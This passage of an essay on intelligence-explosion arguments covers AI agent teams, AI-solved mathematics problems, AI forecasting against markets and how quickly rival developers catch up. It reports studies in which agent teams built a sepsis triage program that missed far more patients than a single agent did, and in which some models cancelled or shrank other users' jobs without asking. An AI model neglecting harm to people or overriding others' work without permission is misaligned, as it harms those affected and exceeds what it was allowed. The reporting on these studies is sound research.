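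If good ideas are simply rarer now, a million AI researchers will have the same trouble finding them, but they might avoid the slowdown if committees, journals and a shortage of attention cause most of it. Yudkowsky leans towards the second explanation. He suspects that a ten-person start-up is often about as innovative as a company of ten thousand, perhaps because any organisation has room for only a few people whose ideas count. The chip figures are some evidence against his view, since chip makers plan centrally and have billions of dollars at stake, yet still needed 18 times the effort.

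Many researchers can also make a lot of progress together even when each extra one adds little. A participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that returns have been diminishing for centuries, including the centuries when people achieved the most. With λ at 0.5, a million researchers still make progress a thousand times as fast as one.

### Whether copies cooperate

People who expect a lot from AI copies often assume that the copies would cooperate almost perfectly, because they have the same abilities and goal. Today's AI agents are a partial test of this assumption. Two copies of a language model have identical skills, but each works from the text in its own context, and they communicate by sending messages, as people do.

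*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In the loosest kind, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. The second kind had an agent in charge, the third debated until its members agreed, and the fourth combined leadership with debate. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with.

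| Type of task | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The financial tasks divide well because one agent can read regulatory filings while others look elsewhere. With one agent in charge of the team, the success rate rose from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, an agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. Teams had one agent look up the recipe, another check supplies that all of them could already see, and a third craft the wall. They used much of their budget telling each other about these steps. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded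 more than about 45% of the time.

The fixed budget makes this a fair test of whether to divide a given amount of thinking, but a rich company can add agents without giving each one a smaller budget. The test also used models from 2025, which are well behind today's. Larger teams still had a drawback in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team, since eight agents can form 28 pairs and sixteen can form 120.

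Copies can also be too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups of Sol, an OpenAI model, completed six on average. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions, the average fell to 5.1, and when each saw a different number, it rose to 7.25. The agents asked for the most popular option about equally often in both cases, but the different numbers kept whole groups from making the same choice at once. People rarely have this problem because no two people start from exactly the same thoughts.

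A shared goal didn't ensure that teams behaved as well as one agent either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because catching that many would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

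The teams usually let more patients die than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so greater ability didn't reliably widen or narrow the gap.

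Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down what a safe system required. This raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points.

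An economy of AI agents would contain many that work for different owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator 64%. Larger teams were more passive. In teams of four, 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with only 25% in teams of sixteen. Some models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, though Opus 5 never did.

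Many of these failures had mundane causes. In group bookings, nearly every special request reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often paid before reading the message. When the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the bookings unchanged. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, though the coordinator did not get the clearer instructions.

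AI copies don't cooperate perfectly, and they fail in ways that are common in large offices. But their owner can correct them much faster than managers can correct an office. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most of their arrangements about thirty times with each model, and a firm that tested thousands of structures could find good ones quickly and copy them. However, which remedies worked in these experiments depended on the task, and putting one agent in charge, as Krush was, makes the team depend on that agent's judgement.

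### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger team to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once proved that the equations do allow this, 88 hours after the first agents began. OpenAI had told different groups of agents to try different approaches, and used another AI program to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

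The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need 41 years to write as much, although it might have avoided many of the dead ends. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages. In a team of 10,000, that is roughly 270 each, or three an hour each. A team that size has about 50 million possible pairs, so most pairs can't have talked directly. The agents ran many fairly separate searches with occasional exchanges, which is a good way to use a large team, judging by Amdahl's law.

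The proof also depended on steps that had to be done in order, however many agents worked on it. The same system had first solved a simpler problem, about fluids without friction, with nearly 100 agents in around 50 hours, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis and his later work with Diego Córdoba. The agents started from their results, which had already produced infinite speeds, but only by pushing the fluid with forces too rough to meet the prize's conditions.

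OpenAI doesn't report how a single agent would have done, so the quality of the model may have mattered more than the size of the team. Other results needed far fewer tokens. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain points called zeros, which bear on how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. Anthropic reports that one research version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2% in two sessions by combining several earlier papers. It used 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. In November AI helped prove the whole hypothesis.

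By the end of 2026, AI had settled many other questions that a whole profession had left open for decades. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939. A collection of ten results from OpenAI included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group can be recovered from an algebraic structure built from it.

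In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question from the late 1970s about how hard some calculations are. For a square of four numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a ten-by-ten square, both have about 3.6 million terms. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* square in about *n*³ steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

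On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operation on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed an operation that doesn't. Specialists had decades to find a five-page argument, so they probably lacked an idea more than hours of work. A short proof can still take a very long search, but it is hard to explain this one as the result of AI merely adding more mathematicians of the usual kind.

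In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to treating such results as the measure of progress in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who used AI on related fluid equations, called the first such proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read", which gives their objection some support. If people have to understand a result before they can build on it, reading proofs will become the slow step. That is a serious loss for mathematics as a human activity, but it would slow AI much less, since a system can use a computer-checked theorem even if no person has understood the proof.

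### When thinking is not the slow part

Mathematics needs little besides thought, but with software somebody also has to decide what to make, review it, test it with users and persuade people to adopt it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law roughly shows how this could happen. Suppose AI makes only coding faster, by a factor of 2.8 (an increase of 180%). If coding had been about 36% of the work, releases would rise by 30%. Even if coding took no time, they would rise by only 56%. These figures are illustrative, because 180% was the largest effect the researchers found, and programmers may have written code that nobody needed or put more into each release. As AI takes over testing and review, those steps will get faster too, but customers may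 still take months to decide whether they want a product.

In some sciences, instruments limit how fast research can go. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mainly be more frustrated about waiting for telescopes. Particle physicists similarly depend on accelerators that take years to build. But he also points out that most laboratories close at night. Their owners would not leave expensive equipment idle if a shortage of it were limiting their research, so faster thinking should help a good deal in most fields.

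Yudkowsky expects a very fast AI to focus on whatever is slowing it down, by designing better instruments and getting more out of data people have already collected. The instruments would still take time to build, and he accepts that such delays could keep an intelligence explosion from being sudden.

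## Whether an AI can forecast better than market prices

An AI that predicted next week's copper price better than traders did could profit from it next week, without waiting for anyone to build new equipment. Financial markets are therefore one of the quickest places to test whether an AI can out-think an institution. But because prices already reflect much of what thousands of traders know, markets are also among the hardest institutions to beat.

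### Why prices are hard to beat

In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama reviewed the evidence for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices fully reflect the available information. He distinguished three versions. In the weak version, nobody can profit by studying past prices. In the semi-strong version, public information such as company accounts doesn't help either. In the strong version, prices reflect even private information. The strong version is clearly false in some cases, since company insiders can make money from what they know.

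*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why market prices are hard to beat with the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. The people selling at $14.81 have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had, and the shares cost a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, and its buying would push the price up. Trading on a piece of knowledge therefore uses up the profit in it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to call this idea "inexploitable prices", because a price can be hard to exploit and still be a poor predictor of next month's price.

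Prices can't be perfectly efficient, because research costs money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices reflected all available information, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who traded without it. Nobody would then pay for research, so nobody would bring new information into prices. In their model, traders keep buying information until the extra profit just covers the cost. The profit exists because other traders' random buying and selling partly hides what the informed traders know.

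AI should beat market prices first in small markets that nobody found worth studying. If it takes $50,000 of an analyst's time to find out whether a small company's shares are overpriced, and the most anyone could make from the answer is $30,000, the error will stay in the price. An AI might do the work for very little. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that took one company's system five minutes and cost $8. These errors should shrink as more traders use AI.

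### A share price as a model of superintelligence

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would make errors, but we couldn't predict them, just as an ordinary investor can't predict the errors in a heavily traded share price. Arbital gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, which a superintelligence couldn't do exactly. But if you expect its guess to be 10% too low, you must have a reason, and the superintelligence could think of the same reason and correct its guess. This applies only when the gap in ability is large, since a chess player slightly better than you will still make blunders that you recognise.

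A reader of the Arbital page tried to prove that any superintelligence would have this property. The reader argued that it wouldn't knowingly keep a bias, and that it would be better than people at every task, including predicting its own remaining errors. So if people could predict an error, the AI could too, and would remove it.

The proof works only if the AI has the same information as the people. A foreman who knows about a spare coil of copper can predict that the AI's estimate of the stock is too low, however clever the AI is. Traders also earn money by correcting market prices. An AI might lack this kind of correction, so it would have to find its own mistakes unless its owners rewarded someone for finding them. The comparison with markets is still a good warning against plans that depend on a superintelligence overlooking something obvious.

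### AI against expert forecasters

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares two models' forecasts of the same event, one at 0.55 and the other at 0.95. If the event happens, they score (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 and (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If it doesn't, they score 0.3025 and 0.9025, so the more confident model gets a much worse score for being wrong.

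If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

No forecaster can remove the second part. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. Small differences in score can therefore reflect real differences in skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of about 30%. The test compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead over the best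 models at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of model progress, and projected a tie in November 2026.

In July, earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the benchmark's superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

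Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with a fixed set of old forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is sound. The institute had already listed the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems, or "bots", forecast the same new questions each season. Ten professional forecasters form one team and the ten best bots form the other, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The results below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

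| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that the professionals gave 22% more probability to what happened, and −0.26 means they gave a quarter of one per cent more. Metaculus reports that in spring the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins. Neither result from 2026 is statistically different from a tie. People still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, which was −12.08 with all 274.

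### AI against the price

A forecaster that matches experts may still not beat a market, and one that can see the market's price can match the market by copying that price. ForecastBench shows its forecasters a market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses this setup to work out how much the forecasters add to the price they are shown.

Of 527 forecasters with enough settled market questions, 442 did clearly worse than the market price on the day their answers were due. This is a hard test, because that price was ten days newer than the one in their instructions. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard also did no better than they would have by copying the older price. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, on a 100-point scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but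 copying it would have scored 70.9, so the changes they made to the price lowered their score.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the exceptions, beating even the fresher price by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points respectively. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, which is needed because a few of the 527 would look good by luck. Dominus argues that the correction is too strict for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand, and that seems right. If Cassi's system had been the only forecaster tested, a result this good would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

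An edge of 0.022 would be large. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that the most anyone can gain over a busy prediction market is about 0.01 to 0.03. By the formula above, a market that is ten percentage points off leaves a gap of 0.01. On ForecastBench, the due-date price scores about 0.077 on average, so even someone who knew every outcome in advance could beat it by only that much.

These prices are also easier to beat than those on Wall Street. Some of ForecastBench's market questions come from Manifold, where people bet play money, and others from Metaculus, where nobody trades. Dominus reports that when the *Financial Times* compared AI with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, the AI only matched the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint covering 25 rounds of ForecastBench, found that larger models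 added no more information to the price than smaller ones, whereas superforecasters added a good deal in the one round where researchers could check. That makes Cassi's result more surprising and gives researchers a good reason to repeat the test on new questions.

### Trials with real money

In the clearest live trial, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. Models that did more research did no better.

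From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, a larger exchange, where they lost only 1.1% on average. They could search all of Polymarket for bets, whereas on Kalshi the researchers had chosen 29 series of markets for them. One model won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, but a high win rate doesn't guarantee a profit. If a trader buys contracts at 80 cents that pay $1 when they win, and 71.4% of them win, the trader loses an average of 8.6 cents per contract.

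A 57-day trial is weak evidence for or against long-run skill. Arbital warns about traders who earn steady small sums by selling options until one bad day wipes them out. Suppose a strategy has a 99% chance each day of making $1 and a 1% chance of losing $150. It loses 51 cents a day on average, but has a 56% chance of going 57 days without a loss. The models in the trial are also well behind today's.

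*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) recorded several models' stock recommendations every day, before anyone knew how the shares would perform. The models mostly picked companies that were in the news. Their portfolios earned no statistically significant extra return once the researchers allowed for the kinds of shares in them.

AI usually looks better in back-tests, which simulate trading in a past period. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) describes one in which eight agents beat a standard mix of shares and bonds. Klement explains in *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026) that a model's training data may include information about the period being tested. Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to prevent models from using such information by hiding the identities of Chinese companies. In their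 simulation, which ran from January 2024 to April 2026, one model gained 85.3% and another lost 24.2%, while the market index gained 36.9%. An investor choosing a model in January 2024 wouldn't have known which to pick.

Some firms report large live profits. The founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Exceptional gains like this are much more likely to be reported than losses. But luck probably doesn't explain so large a gain if it came from hundreds of separate bets, and an AI that checks every small market each week is well placed to find the errors that Grossman and Stiglitz predict.

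### Why a better forecaster can't take everything

At the same rate, another seven months would have turned the $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said this was impossible. Kalshi has only so much easy money, the AI had already taken it, and competitors with similar systems were fighting over the rest.

Stock markets are far larger, but big orders there move the price. A common rule of thumb is

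price shift ≈ σ × √(*Q*/*V*),

where σ is how much the share typically moves in a day, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the day's total trading. If a share moves 2% a day, an order for 10% of the day's trading shifts its price by about 2% × √0.1, or 0.6%.

Suppose this share is 1% too cheap, an AI detects the error, and $100 million of the share trades each day. If the AI buys a quarter of that volume, it pushes the price up by the full 1% and has nothing left to gain. Assume, for simplicity, that it pays the full price increase caused by its order on every share it buys. Its most profitable order is then about 11% of the day's trading, which earns roughly $37,000. Under this rule, profit grows with the cube of the pricing error, so an AI that found a 2% error would make eight times as much.

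This limit applies to each trade, so an AI could still become very rich by making many of them. If it found a 1% error in a thousand such shares every trading day, it would make over $9 billion a year. But other traders, some with AI of their own, watch for unusual buying and would start to trade the same way. As the errors shrank, the AI's profits would fall much faster than the errors did. An AI that could out-forecast every market would probably make a fortune before prices came to reflect most of what it knew.

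### What no forecaster can know

Some outcomes are unpredictable for anyone. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* bases its argument on chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, as errors in weather forecasts very roughly do, then measuring today's weather a thousand times as precisely adds only about twenty days of useful forecasts, and measuring it a million times as precisely adds about forty. More intelligence can improve the calculation, but it can't supply the missing measurements.

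Markets are also hard to forecast because people react to forecasts. If traders learn that a trusted AI expects copper to rise on Friday, they will buy on Thursday, and the price may not rise on Friday.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits leave AI little room to outperform the best people in some fields. Astral Codex Ten quotes their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They expect a high "irreducible error", which corresponds to the *q*(1 − *q*) in the Brier formula. The ties of 2026 fit this prediction, but they would also occur if AI were on its way past the human level. In Metaculus's figures, individual models have been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so it should become clear within a year or two whether AI will pass that level.

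How much error is irreducible also depends on how much a forecaster can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, who works with the company, says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Much of what looks like chance may therefore be predictable from documents that forecasters haven't had time to read.

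Markets also seem to miss public information. America's main share index reached a record high on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan, then lost a third of its value by 23 March. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that markets should have reacted earlier to Covid, to bad American mortgages before 2008, and to the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. He argued that if investors react late even in cases like these, nobody should count on them to make AI's economic effects arrive early and smoothly. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen by only 1.5% in the previous few days, after drifting down by 2.5% over the two weeks before that. Yudkowsky agreed that a fall of about 2% was close to noise, and said he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself.

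A crash alone doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong. Suppose a share is worth $100 if all goes well and $50 after a disaster that has a 4% chance. The right price is $98. If the disaster happens, the share falls by 49%, and everyone who had worried about it seems to have known better than the market. People also remember the warnings that came true. Covid is the best of Yudkowsky's three examples because, as *If Anyone Builds It* mentions, some investors made good money by acting on public information. An AI that read everything might catch more such cases, though it would have to avoid losing too much money on false alarms.

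### Forecasts and plans

A badly run company can have an efficient share price. Arbital notes that many traders may know about a company's mistake for years, but the mistake continues because they can't make money by correcting it.

Forecasting better than market prices and planning better than an institution take different skills. De Neufville observes that decision-makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why it is likely, what would change it, and how the alternatives compare.

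Comparing every alternative soon becomes impractical. A mine operator with twenty yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible plans, or just over a million. At $8 a forecast, forecasting the outcome of every plan would cost $8.4 million, and the best plan might still involve an option nobody had listed.

Choosing the plan with the best forecast also creates a bias. Imagine a thousand plans that are all really worth $100 million, and a forecaster whose estimates are right on average but typically miss by $10 million either way. The most promising plan will appear to be worth about $132 million, because it is the one the forecaster overestimated most. A good planner has to mark down the estimates or try the best few plans on a small scale first. Scores on separate questions, such as those from ForecastBench, don't measure how well an AI handles this bias.

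## Whether one developer's gains stay with it or spread to rivals

In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, because knowledge soon crosses borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year, compared with about 3% for Australia's, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because human genes did not spread to chimpanzees. If every improvement to the human brain had spread to them too, humans might have become just as clever without leaving them behind.

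Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson depends on whether one AI developer's discoveries soon spread to its rivals. If they do, even very fast progress will advance the whole industry together. Otherwise, a small lead could grow until nobody can challenge the leader.

### Yudkowsky's two scenarios

Yudkowsky sketched two extreme versions of an intelligence explosion.

| Condition | Local | Distributed |
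|---|---|---|
| Designs | AIs differ so much that they can't use one another's improvements | AIs are similar enough to trade skills and code |
| Projects | A few lead the field | There are very many |
| Source of progress | The leading AI gains from a basic improvement that no other project has | Nearly all of an AI's gains come from other AIs or published research |
| Secrecy | Projects publish little, as hedge funds do | Selling an innovation pays better than keeping it |
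| Unity | An AI can spread across more hardware and keep one set of goals | A large AI has to split into parts with their own goals |
| Leads | A late jump in ability turns a lead of days into a huge gap | Someone is always close behind the leader |
| Laggards | The leader can shut them down or hold them back | They catch up on cheap knowledge, and the leaders don't destroy or absorb them |
| Result | One AI in control | Much trade and no overall coordination |

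The real world could combine conditions from both columns, and very high returns could outweigh the rest. Yudkowsky gives an example, which he finds implausible, of a simple trick that leads to superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time. The finder would also have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because keeping it secret would bring far more.

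Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario mainly because he expected high returns. He gave less weight to the variety of AI designs in 2013, and he respected Hanson's argument that it would shrink. He also moved towards Hanson's view because of chess, where programs improved faster once developers published their code. He thought the two scenarios might even be close enough in likelihood for policy to decide between them, for instance by giving a well-intentioned project more money and computing power than its nearest rival.

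An intelligence explosion spread across many AIs could still leave people behind. AIs could pass a better algorithm to one another, but nobody could install it in a human brain. Yudkowsky compares humanity in this scenario to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital and that can stay poor indefinitely while the rest of the world grows rich.

### A small model of copying

A simple model shows how copying and growth interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let *L* be the leader's ability and *R* the ability of the rest. The leader grows at rate *a*. The rest grow at rate *b* through their own work, and also close the gap at rate *c* by copying:

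d*L*/d*t* = *aL*

d*R*/d*t* = *bR* + *c*(*L* − *R*)

The ratio *R*/*L* then settles at *c*/(*a* − *b* + *c*).

Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 2 a year, so that rivals would close half the gap in about four months if the leader stopped improving. If *a* is 1, the leader's ability grows 2.7-fold in a year and rivals settle at 2/2.8, or 71%, of the leader's level. If *a* is 10, the leader's ability doubles every 25 days and rivals settle at 2/11.8, or 17%. Copying that keeps rivals close today would therefore no longer keep them close if the leader sped up enough.

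Rivals can be fewer months behind the leader and still have a much smaller share of its ability. In the first case, they are four months behind and have 71% of the leader's ability. In the second, they are only two months behind but have a sixth of its ability. To stay at 71%, they would have to copy about twelve times as fast as before, closing half of any gap in ten days. AI would help somewhat, since it can speed up copying as well as discovery. But it can't make the leader release a model sooner, and rivals may have to wait for data centres.

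Unless growth is extremely fast, a week's lead matters much less than Yudkowsky's local scenario suggests. At *a* = 10, it gives the leader an advantage of about 21%. For a tenfold advantage, the leader would have to double about every two days, close to the pace that Hanson found so hard to believe.

### How closely rivals follow

According to Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom expected gaps between AI projects to resemble the years or decades between countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. The gaps between AI developers have been much shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.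 These estimates come from benchmark scores, so they may miss differences in work that benchmarks measure badly.

Rivals can catch up by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested this in its January 2025 report on its model R1. A smaller model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after practising on its own through reinforcement learning. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce.

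A developer that sells access to a model can't easily stop customers from collecting its answers and using them to train another model, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Companies can look for such accounts and hide their models' detailed reasoning, but their models still have to give customers useful answers. But distillation doesn't reveal how the original developer made its model, and nobody can use it on a model they can't access.

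Chips are harder to copy than ideas. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was these restrictions rather than a lack of money. A developer with few chips can still distil a rival's model, which takes much less computing than discovering the same abilities, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. The controls therefore push AI towards the local scenario even when the research is public.

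The two leading American companies seem to be very close in capability. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November 2026. They may have found the proofs on different days, since a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish it as soon as a rival does. But neither was far enough ahead to have the result to itself for long.

### What developers sell and what they keep

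As Hanson expected, AI developers pay for new research by selling access to earlier results. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers who pay by usage provided 83% of its 2025 revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost the company more than ten times its revenue in 2023, but only 48% of it by early 2026.

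Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 that Todd covered. The companies used the money to buy more computing power. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected it to recover.

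Selling access to an AI spreads its use much more widely than it spreads the ability to build one. In Yudkowsky's distributed scenario, a developer is like the novelist Stephen King, who earns more by selling a book to everyone than by keeping it to himself. But someone who buys a novel gets the whole text, while Anthropic's customers get answers from a model that stays on computers the company controls.

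A developer can also sell one model while using a better one for its own research. This partly solves the problem facing Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which would lose either its lead or its revenue. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the companies also run their models on roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. If a leader uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, a rival who matches the release three months later is nine months behind.

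Even so, Anthropic couldn't withdraw from the market for long. By Mowshowitz's account, in October 2026 it had $131 billion on hand and commitments of more than $530 billion to buy or lease computing over the next eight to ten years. Hanson's point that isolation costs revenue therefore still applies. The need for revenue limits how much a developer can hold back, but doesn't prevent it from holding back its best model for some months.

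### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on progress inside a leading developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. While METR was there, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

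METR's staff carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and answers.

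The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

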